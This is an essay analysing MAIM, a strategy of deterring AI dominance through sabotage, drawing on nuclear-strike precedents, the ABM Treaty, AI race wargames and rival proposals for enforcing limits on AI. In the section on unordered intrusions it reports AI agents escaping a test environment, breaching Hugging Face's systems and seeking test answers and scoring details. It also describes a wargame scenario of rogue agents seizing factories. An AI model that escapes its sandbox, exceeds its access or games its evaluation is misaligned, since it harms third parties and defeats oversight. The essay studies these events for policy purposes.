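Iran fits the pattern fairly well. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack there was less likely than the press suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought directly. The two countries exchanged missile fire in 2024, and Israel's campaign began in 2025. Fuhrmann and Kreps had also warned that an attack would achieve little, because Iran had spread out its facilities, probably after learning from Osirak.

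The targets in the 2009 study were all states without nuclear weapons, so its finding about retaliation is weak evidence of how the United States or China would respond to attacks on their superintelligence projects. Fuhrmann adds that all the states attacked before they had nuclear weapons were undemocratic. The United States is a nuclear-armed democracy, so an attack on an American project would differ from these cases in both respects.

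Even among weaker targets, governments have often held back. Fuhrmann writes that the likely military consequences helped to dissuade the United States from bombing North Korea in 1994, as they had earlier helped to dissuade it from bombing China. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Indian officials worried about condemnation abroad. These cases seem to conflict with the statistical result. A likely explanation is that fear of the consequences sometimes stops states from carrying out attacks but doesn't stop them from planning them.

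Most known cases involving a nuclear-armed target were plans that were never carried out. Some American officials and commentators called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s. During border fighting in 1969, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear facilities, though Burr and Richelson say its real intent is still unclear. The exception in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq, which fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant during the 1991 war and missed by a long way.

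The historical record is strong evidence that a government frightened by a rival's project will spy on it, draw up options and look for partners, and reasonable evidence that it will attack if the rival is much weaker. It is weak evidence that one nuclear power would bomb another's datacentres, and Hendrycks himself thinks such strikes are unnecessary. Covert sabotage between nuclear powers is more plausible because a saboteur can hope to avoid retaliation. The precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, which slowed Iran's uranium enrichment but had little other effect.

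Superintelligence could still be an exception. None of the programmes in these cases threatened to make the attacker's nuclear deterrent useless, as a strategic monopoly would. A state that expected to lose its deterrent might take risks that Kennedy's successors refused. But this argument rests on the size of the stakes, and no historical case has tested it.

Pakistani officials also considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984, but in 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of these facilities every January since 1992. Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China promise to leave each other's AI projects alone is much closer to this agreement than MAIM is.

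### The treaty that kept both sides exposed

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the precedent for leaving AI projects open to attack, as states would under MAIM. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they cut this to one site each.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was unusually easy to check. The United States and the Soviet Union each relied on their own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. A national missile defence would have needed enormous radars, which take years to build and are impossible to hide. In 1983 the United States spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. Satellites could also reveal the excavation for a large underground datacentre,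 but not a company improving its software security or moving work to a smaller hidden site.

The United States and the Soviet Union also gave up less in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty than MAIM would require. Missile defences were expensive and probably wouldn't have worked, and the treaty helped both countries keep their ability to retaliate. The owner of an AI project left open to sabotage would have no equivalent safeguard and would be relying on rivals to judge correctly when an attack was warranted.

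The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave, arguing that it needed defences against smaller hostile states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002 without a crisis. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia then abandoned START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never come into force, but weeks earlier the two countries had signed another agreement to cut their deployed warheads.

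The longer-term effects were worse. The United States began installing interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004. In 2018 Putin unveiled several new weapons designed to get past missile defences, including a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal. Russia might have built some of them anyway, since its work on gliders began in the Soviet period. Still, this is roughly what McNamara warned of in the 1960s, when he argued that defences on one side would lead the other to build more offensive weapons.

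Russia had years to respond because missile defences improved slowly, and its existing arsenal could overwhelm them in the meantime. A state whose rival left an agreement on AI vulnerability might have much less time. At the recent rate of growth, the computing capacity of the largest AI datacentre would grow by about 80 percent during a six-month notice period.

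## What crisis exercises and the conduct of states show

None of the historical cases involved superintelligence, so researchers have also run exercises in which people play governments in an AI race. Abecassis's MIRI essay describes two series of these exercises. Players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, which slowed both sides without stopping either. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development, though he acknowledged that his sample was limited.

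In their descriptive case for MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that states would sabotage rival projects, and the players did so readily. They also predicted that states would hold back once they expected sabotage, but players whose projects were under attack kept going. Abecassis calls this dynamic stable, though it is a slower race rather than the stalemate MAIM is supposed to produce.

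### Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 exercises

One of the two series is Intelligence Rising (which Abecassis calls "Superintelligence Rising"), a role-playing game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019. People play it around a table with cards and dice (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025).

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account, drawing on facilitators' experience of 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players used espionage, and "in quite a few games" the runner-up attacked the leader. Axios also reports that governments that had fallen behind sometimes turned to military action. Supply disruptions slowed AI development but didn't stop it, as Abecassis also saw.

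The attackers were usually behind. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a state with little chance of winning to gain more from stopping others' projects than from running its own, and these players seem to have reasoned the same way.

The last of the 43 games took place about eight months before *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, so the players can't have got the idea of attacking a leader's project from the paper. This is some of the better evidence that MAIM describes incentives people notice for themselves. It also weakens the worry that publicity for MAIM would give officials the idea of attacking, although a game about an AI race may also suggest it.

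The games are much weaker evidence of how often real governments would attack. "Quite a few" is a facilitator's impression, not a rate. Even an exact count would leave a wide margin of error. If the runner-up had attacked in about half of the 43 games, the true rate among similar players could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 65 percent. More games would narrow that range but wouldn't fix the larger problem, which is that people who choose to spend a day on an AI race game probably take powerful AI more seriously than most ministers do, and they lose nothing by starting a simulated war.

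Games are even weaker evidence about what sabotage can achieve. Players decide whether to attack a datacentre, but the rules, the dice or the facilitator determine how much damage the attack does. If the designers assume that developers can recover from sabotage, sabotage in the game will only cause delays. The finding that attacks slowed both sides therefore can't confirm the engineering argument that real attacks would too, because the designers may have built the same assumption into the game.

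The second series, of roughly 25 tabletop exercises, contributed to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025 and present as a best guess. They also took comments from more than 100 people while developing it. The scenario doesn't provide the missing rate either, because it tells one story with two endings and doesn't tally the results of the exercises.

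A defender of MAIM could object that none of this tests the regime Hendrycks and Khoja want, in which governments explain their escalation ladders and talk regularly about what they will tolerate. This is true at least of the Intelligence Rising games, which took place before anyone had proposed that regime. A better test would compare how often the leader stopped in games with an agreed ladder and inspections and in games without them.

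### RAND's exercises

RAND has run a separate series called Day After AGI, in which ten to sixteen people play the top committee of the US National Security Council for two hours. They hear about a crisis, discuss options and recommend a course of action to the president. The situation then changes, usually for the worse, and they do it again. In RAND's own account of the series, Girven calls the sessions a growing empirical base for understanding how people make these decisions.

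The Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to the situation MAIM describes. Players learn that China's leadership has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second round, a leading American company announces that it has crossed what it regards as the AGI threshold and asks the government for help. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs.

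Players disagreed about whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage, and their recommendations depended on their answers. Those who expected one wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

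This fits the prediction that fear of a strategic monopoly creates pressure to act, but the response also depends heavily on whether officials share that fear. Given the same intelligence about a Chinese project, some players moved towards confrontation and others towards a deal. Confrontation could also take forms other than sabotage. When players discussed what was holding American AI companies back, they often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some wanted to give the companies classified data. A government alarmed by a rival's project can respond by speeding up its own, which MAIM is meant to discourage.

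Predd and colleagues also found that players had to decide whether the technical claims were true. China had given itself twelve months to reach its goal, and an American company said it had already got there. If either claim was mostly bravado, it would not justify an attack.

A companion report covers the Robot Insurgency scenario, which begins with a massive cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and that these agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories.

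*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise, with 50 places in all. Current or former senior US officials filled seven places, other current or former government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the remaining 33. The mix varied a lot between groups. Everyone in one group had government experience, while nine of the twelve people in another were junior analysts.

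In every run, players first wanted to know who was behind the attack. If it was China, they would treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to keep China from moving in places like the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they would want China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues point out that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week. Players were also more inclined to respond aggressively when they feared further attacks.

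Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that MAIM doesn't rely on identifying the saboteur may be right about a government's decision to start a project. Once sabotage had happened, however, these players cared more about who the attacker was than about almost anything else, and a mistake could have led them to act against China for something it had not done. But they found some measures worth taking whoever was to blame, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating datacentres that might be compromised.

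MAIM depends on how the United States and China would each react to the other's AI projects. RAND's players represented only the American side, so their discussions provide some evidence of how people with Washington experience might react to a Chinese project, but none of how Chinese officials would react to an American one.

### Four kinds of conduct by states

What states actually do would be better evidence than any crisis exercise, as long as it is clear what each kind of act could show. A spy copying a company's files and a missile hitting a datacentre can each have causes unrelated to deterring superintelligence, even though both may look like steps on the escalation ladder.

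| Conduct | Bearing on MAIM |
|---|---|
| Espionage against AI developers | Weak support, because a state may only want to copy the technology |
| A public threat against a particular AI project | Strong support for the claim that states try to deter such projects |
| Sabotage of a project because of what its AI could do | Strong support for the claim that states will act, though the threat has then failed to deter |
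| An attack on a datacentre in an ordinary war | None, unless the attacker meant to stop AI development |

Abecassis asked in April 2025 why the world was not already seeing threats and sabotage "beyond export controls". Export controls show some of the same motive, since they aim to slow a rival's AI. But they deny the rival something it wants to buy, whereas a maiming attack damages something it already has. A state can also impose export controls without entering anyone's network or risking much retaliation in kind.

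The United States has since used export controls on finished models as well. In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion that the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, a scaled-back version of its Mythos model, and that the company had to disable both models. This is good evidence that officials will act quickly in response to a model's capabilities, but here they used legal means against an American company.

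Covert sabotage is hard to count because outsiders never hear about an attack that the victim attributes to bad luck. A lack of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that states had not tried it.

The damage to Amazon's datacentres in the Gulf in March 2026 belongs in the last row of the table. The strikes show that a government at war will attack datacentres, but Iran would have had the same reasons to fire even if superintelligence were impossible.

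### American statements about winning

American leaders have made little effort to reassure rivals. An opinion article in Common Dreams recounts that when President Trump was asked in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said. The article also quotes David Sacks, who coordinated the AI Action Plan of July 2025, as saying that the country had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power. It also cites a November 2025 executive order that compared the Genesis Mission, a new AI programme, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

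Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had warned against almost exactly this language eight months before the order. If Chinese leaders took it literally, they would have the motive MAIM assumes, but they could also take it as ordinary political talk about industry and jobs. The Genesis Mission is mainly a programme for using AI in scientific research, and a promise to "win AI" doesn't mean anyone is building a system to override China's nuclear deterrent.

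It is harder to tell how Beijing reads these statements. Kluth thinks China sees no way to ease off without losing as long as it is slightly behind. Abecassis sees a clear Chinese intention to match or overtake the United States through science and technology, and doubts that either country would accept inferiority. If they are right, China would respond to American ambition mainly by racing. But these are judgements by outside observers, and Abecassis calls for more work on how Chinese strategic culture and attitudes to risk differ from American ones. A statement by a Chinese official about what China would do to an American superintelligence project would be much stronger evidence.

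### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents carried out an attack that a government might easily have blamed on a foreign state. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find security flaws in software, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. About 1,200 agents set up an improvised message board and exchanged techniques. No human had told them to attack anyone, but some broke out of the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Common Dreams reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, and that the agents were after the solutions to their test. METR, which also investigated, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

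Hugging Face, an important AI company, disclosed the large and skilful attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it found only on 20 July, after the attack had been public for four days, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

The two companies were on good enough terms to sort this out, and no foreign government was involved. If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese developer's datacentre and interrupted a training run, Chinese officials would have seen a sophisticated intrusion from American infrastructure into one of their most valuable projects. An attack from the second or third rung of the escalation ladder would look the same to them. Players in the Robot Insurgency games had a similar problem working out who was behind an attack, and they would have sent the United States towards war or cooperation depending on the answer.

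MAIM makes this kind of mistake more dangerous. A government that doesn't expect sabotage might look first for a criminal or an accident, but one that has accepted MAIM is ready to blame a rival's sabotage. The confusion can also help a real saboteur, who could blame the damage on a runaway test.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a dialogue on advanced AI. In August CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, had recommended diplomatic channels on AI with both allies and China, with the possible arrival of AGI on the agenda.

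An incident channel could help with a case like the July intrusion. American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts that a company had lost control of a test, and could share logs to support the claim. The logs would matter more than the assurance, which Chinese officials would have some reason to doubt, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. American officials would also have to wait for the company to work out what had happened. On 16 July, the US government could not have used OpenAI's findings to give a truthful explanation, because OpenAI had not yet made them.

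The two governments could use the channel to move towards MAIM, by explaining their escalation ladders as Hendrycks and Khoja would like, or away from it, by exchanging the promises of non-interference that Mazarr proposes. Most likely they will use it first for something more modest, such as asking whether a strange intrusion was an accident, which would be useful under either approach.

In the same list of recommendations, CNAS urged the United States to keep its technology from helping Chinese AI and to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China's AI development. It evidently saw no contradiction in preparing for both. So by August 2026, a mainstream think tank took intervention seriously enough to want the government to rehearse it, though officials would still need an exercise to work out when they would intervene.

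### Why open threats might be missing

The question Abecassis raised about threats and sabotage has at least four possible answers, and they have very different consequences for MAIM.

Leaders may not believe that superintelligence is coming. Miotti says that most policymakers still don't take the danger seriously, even though the government has begun to respond to particular models. He quotes the head of the National Security Agency as confirming that Mythos got into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Miotti is campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, so he has an interest in making the danger vivid, but the export controls suggest that officials were worried about something. Fearing a model's hacking ability is still very different from fearing a strategic monopoly. Trump's answer in September also suggests disbelief, since he treated AI as a contest the United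 States could win and said the catastrophes people warn about would never happen.

If states have held back because they doubt that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage, MAIM is a forecast about conditions that do not yet exist. Runs of RAND's Two Moonshots exercise give this explanation some support, since the players who wanted aggressive action were those who believed in such an advantage.

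Another possibility is that the gap between the leading countries is too small to frighten anyone into making threats. Kluth describes Trump as believing that the United States is only slightly ahead. A country that close behind can reasonably hope to catch up, and it has valuable AI projects of its own that a rival could hit in return. If this explanation is right, threats should become more likely as the gap widens. The gap should widen if AI research is accelerating inside American companies, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests, and Chinese companies can't keep pace.

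China could wait even if the gap is large. Delaney thinks that if the final advance takes months or years, China will probably have time to notice and respond. A government that expects a warning gains little by threatening early, and doing so would hurt it diplomatically and reveal what it was watching.

Governments may also be making threats in private, and it could take decades for the records to come out, as it did with Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev. A private warning can deter a government that believes it. It works less well on the private companies that make many of the decisions in the United States, unless officials pass it on. But this explanation is compatible with almost any silence, so it can account for evidence against MAIM but can't count as support.

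Finally, the theory may be wrong. Mazarr says that the threat of sabotage "just isn't credible", mainly because an attacker would have to hit so many targets. Delaney also gives a reason to doubt that states would want to attack. Even a superintelligence might struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, because states can keep their nuclear command systems physically disconnected from outside networks. A plan to disable every weapon by other means would have to succeed before the victim noticed. If leaders expect their nuclear weapons to keep working, losing the AI race would be a serious setback but would not leave them at the winner's mercy, so they would have much less reason to risk a war over a datacentre.

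Disbelief and a small gap together seem the most likely explanation, because they fit what American officials have said and done without requiring hidden threats. But they are hard to distinguish from a mistaken theory, since all three predict no open threats while the leading countries stay close together. A clearer test would come if one country opened a clear lead and its rival's leaders came to believe that the lead could be decisive. MAIM predicts that those leaders would threaten the project and probably sabotage it. If they only spent more on their own AI, that would be strong evidence against MAIM's descriptive claim.

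## Other proposals to back limits on AI with force

In March 2023, two years before TIME published the case for MAIM, it published a blunter proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded MIRI. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* responded to an open letter that asked developers to pause advanced AI for six months, which Yudkowsky thought was far too little. He called on governments to shut down all large training runs and large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI). Governments would track every GPU sold and cap the computing power that anyone, including militaries, could use for training. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient.

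Countries would agree to these rules and enforce them on everyone else. If a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the article said, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a broken moratorium. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported the article as a call to threaten countries that refused to comply with nuclear weapons. The airstrikes got much more attention than the agreement that was supposed to justify them.

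Under MAIM, each state judges for itself which of its rivals' projects are intolerable. Yudkowsky wanted states to use force only to enforce a rule that they also obeyed. Later proposals combine force and agreement in other ways. One of the most recent, *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026), doesn't rely on states for punishment.

| Proposal | Forbidden act | Who enforces | Means | If deterrence fails |
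|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | A bid for AI dominance, especially an intelligence recursion | Each rival state | Sabotage, up to missile strikes | Rivals climb the escalation ladder |
| Yudkowsky's moratorium | Large training runs and GPU clusters | Members of the agreement | Airstrikes | Members accept the risk of war |
| Abecassis's earlier red lines | Advanced chip fabrication or large concentrations of computing power | Rival states | Denial, by means he leaves open | Not specified |
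| "Threat of Sabotage" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Whatever states come to treat as a red line | Each rival state | Cyberattacks, corrupted training data, strikes on datacentres | Escalation |
| Draft treaty by MIRI researchers | Training above a fixed limit, hidden chips, banned research | Any member, with later review by a council | Sanctions first, then sabotage, seizure or military force | Leaders may abandon the treaty and race |
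| *Against racing to AGI* | Whatever nations agree is unsafe | Parties to the agreement | Economic sanctions as a baseline | Not specified |
| Manheim's agreement | Breaking any widely endorsed AI agreement | The future superintelligence | Denying its creators the benefits, or punishing them | The defector has a superintelligence that ignores the agreement |
| Hardening, from Wildeford and Delaney | Sabotage of American AI projects | The United States | Fortification, secrecy, massive retaliation | War |

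### Whether a moratorium needs force

Katzke and Futerman quote Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes and doubt that a treaty would need them. They argue that fear of the conflict an arms race would cause "may be enforcement enough" if leaders understood how dangerous the race was for everyone. This argument follows from their view of the race as a trust dilemma.

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar view in *Against racing to AGI*, and their payoffs can illustrate how much trust restraint would require. If both states hold back, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 5p from restraint and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better if p is above one-third. An expected penalty of half a unit for racing would lower that threshold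 to one-sixth. These fractions are only illustrative, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the ranking of the outcomes to be taken seriously, but they show why even a modest penalty could help two states that both want restraint and barely trust each other.

Katzke and Futerman assume that leaders understand the danger. If one capable government didn't, and so rejected this ranking, fear of a race would not restrain it, and the other countries would need another way to stop it. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, keeps military force available for use against governments that wrongly expect a recklessly built superintelligence to benefit them.

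### Moving the red line back

Abecassis thought MAIM's red line came too late and was too hard to see. In his MIRI essay, he suggested drawing it at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. Rivals could watch for either long before anyone ran an intelligence recursion. Sabotage should also work better at that stage, because a chip factory is harder to replace than a model, which a developer can restore from a saved copy. Abecassis accepted that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

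Companies have already crossed such a line, so threatening the existing sites would mean forcing their owners to give something up. This is compellence, which strategists generally consider harder than deterrence. A line that banned only further growth would avoid this problem, but it might leave enough chips in place for a recursion.

Seven months later Abecassis and three MIRI colleagues, Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, set numerical thresholds for an early limit on AI development in the draft treaty. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It also bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, outside a monitored site. The two limits reinforce each other, because 16 chips would need about two years to reach the training limit even if each sustained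 10¹⁵ operations a second.

These rules are much clearer than a ban on "fully" automated research, but they also forbid far more, so many more activities could in principle lead to an attack. For example, Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit, and hardly anyone would call that model an attempt at world domination.

A limit on computing power also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a developer within the limit could build a model that would have needed over 200 times as much computing power at the start. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training, and would enforce the ban through interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.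 Bombing a datacentre would not stop developers elsewhere from using an idea that researchers had already shared. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the same problem for MAIM, and conclude that sabotage could slow AI temporarily but probably not halt it permanently.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Barnett and Scher had earlier described something very close to MAIM in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's research agenda of May 2025. In "Threat of Sabotage", one of the agenda's four possible futures, AI progress stays slow because countries sabotage each other's projects or threaten to. Barnett and Scher don't recommend this future. They favour a halt, in which countries build the means to stop AI together and then use them, and they judge that it would carry a low risk of both war and losing control of AI. They judge the risk of war under "Threat of Sabotage" to be high, the same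 as for an American race to superintelligence, but the risk of losing control to be medium, compared with high for the race.

The scenario largely depends on AI companies having security strong enough to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing a model, but weak enough for states to watch the project and sabotage it. Hendrycks similarly recommends SL3 or SL4 over SL5.

This balance would be hard to keep. A company can't leave its systems open only to responsible governments, so a datacentre that American spies can enter is probably open to other capable intelligence services too. If AI makes hacking easier, criminals may be able to break into systems that only states can enter now. A company that used AI to strengthen its defences against criminals might also shut out states without meaning to.

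Barnett and Scher think stability depends mainly on how well states can see and sabotage each other's projects, and on how long a secret breakout would take. Governments could make a breakout slower by dismantling datacentres or chip plants, as navies scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They could also ban datacentres in bunkers and submarines. Barnett and Scher ask what the acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be. If states adopted enough of these measures, a standoff that began with threats could gradually become a halt based on consent.

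It could also become more dangerous if projects became so secure that only missiles could stop them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced AI in a particular datacentre, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work. To uphold deterrence, the government considers firing on the datacentre, at the risk of nuclear war.

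Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see another danger in the AI systems themselves. Countries under a deterrence regime would want AI that could police their rivals and prevail over them, and training it for this might make it more inclined to seek power. But slower AI development would give researchers more time to learn how to make AI safe. They don't know which effect would be larger, and they leave open whether states should pursue deterrence. They are much more confident about cooperation, and think deterrence might allow more time for it.

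### Deterring the saboteur instead

The hardening strategy that Wildeford and Delaney describe would use force to protect US AI projects from sabotage, rather than to limit AI development, and would keep open the possibility of a decisive victory. They note that this could be easier to defend politically at home, where opponents might portray a deal made under Chinese threats as giving in to blackmail. The reader who defended MAIM in the comments called a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening", because it could protect a datacentre without extra physical defences.

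The threat is most believable as a response to a missile strike. It is much weaker against covert sabotage, because Washington would have to start a major war over a training run that might have failed by itself. Washington would therefore have to rely on secrecy and fortification to stop sabotage. If these worked, China would have to choose between a missile strike and acceptance, which is the choice that worries Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

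Hardening also does not limit the project it protects. The United States could lose control of its AI even if nobody attacked, and China would have strong reason to harden its own projects too. The strategy makes most sense to someone who fears a Chinese victory or a successful Chinese attack more than an uncontrolled superintelligence.

### Leaving the punishment to the superintelligence

In October 2026, David Manheim proposed a broad public agreement that anyone who breaks the accepted rules on AI should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence would enforce it, so the proposal needs no missiles or inspectors. If the AI had absorbed ordinary human ideas of fairness and learned that its creators had cheated, it could deny them the benefits or punish them. Wide publicity would make it hard for cheats to keep the agreement out of the AI's training data.

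Manheim argues that a defector should worry whatever kind of AI it builds, because a superintelligence that shares human values might turn against its creators for cheating, and one that doesn't would be dangerous to them anyway.

In the earlier illustration of a racing state, the prize was 100 and the further loss was 100, so sabotage would deter the state only if it was more than 50 percent likely to succeed. If the state thought there was an even chance that its own AI would withhold the prize, the expected prize would be 50 and the threshold would fall to 33 percent.

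Manheim's agreement is weakest against an AI that simply obeys its owner. A government seeking dominance would try to build one, and would fear the agreement only if it doubted that it could. Manheim accepts that such an AI is possible but calls it disastrous and self-defeating because nobody could trust it. A government confident in its engineers may disagree. The proposal would also give AI systems a reason to act against their owners, which fits badly with efforts to keep AI under human control. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally", which seems about right. The agreement would take few resources and could not lead to a mistaken bombing.

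### What an agreement changes

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, define arms control for military AI as diplomatic frameworks that limit dangerous uses, and give MAIM as a prominent example. That definition fits the fuller version of MAIM, which includes inspections and agreed limits, but in the basic version a state that sabotages a rival acts only on its own judgement.

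An agreement is most useful against the objection that backing limits with force legitimises attack. Under the MIRI draft, a state that uses force must publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the other state's government. Because the ban also applies to the state using force, that state can't easily use the rule to cripple a competitor while continuing its own project.

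The draft also gives members a way to settle doubts before anyone attacks. A member accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then calls for an inspection, the member must open the site within 24 hours. The basic form of MAIM does not require a suspicious government to wait that long before attacking.

But in the most important cases, members would still decide for themselves whether to use force. The draft lets any member use force on "credible evidence", and the council reviews the attack afterwards. Members are supposed to try sanctions and other measures first, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations, and a government that believed a rival was close to superintelligence would surely call that an emergency. The council's founding members are the United States and China, and its inspections require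 consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Enforcement between the two countries would therefore be much like MAIM, but with better information.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think cooperation with limited, agreed enforcement is unlikely to increase the risk of military escalation. Whether this is true of the MIRI draft depends on its inspections. Members promise not to retaliate for justified attacks, which makes attacking less risky. Like cheap cyberattacks under MAIM, this would encourage attacks on weak evidence unless inspectors could clear innocent sites. It is also hard to imagine either superpower keeping the promise after missiles hit its territory.

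Countries that never signed would get few of these protections. They would have no regular inspectors to vouch for their datacentres, no seat on the council, and no commitment about retaliation to keep. An attack on one of them would be based on worse evidence and would be more likely to start a war, unless the country was too weak to respond. Countries outside the agreement would see it as other states acting jointly on their own judgement.

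Under the MIRI draft, even a country that leaves remains open to attack if it works towards superintelligence. A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it has to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, which followed its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those sanctions are a precedent for continued pressure, but they were a Security Council decision and are far milder than letting any one member launch an attack.

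A closer precedent in the draft is Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 after Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors. Iraq was under binding Security Council resolutions, which gave the attackers a better justification because they could say they were enforcing an international rule. Russia and China condemned the bombing anyway, and the inspectors didn't return for four years, so the attackers lost their view of Iraq's programme.

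Scher and colleagues hope very few countries will stay outside their agreement. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips, which gives governments a reason to join, though those chips would be supervised. Sanctions could pressure the rest, and an American-Chinese coalition would have enormous influence over chips and trade. Even so, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and India, Pakistan and Israel still built nuclear weapons outside it, as North Korea did after leaving. The world has lived with those exceptions, but Scher and colleagues say that with superintelligence even one would be too many. If a nuclear-armed country such as Russia stayed out and sanctions failed, the members would have to decide whether to attack it without having inspectors there or any promise that it would not strike back.
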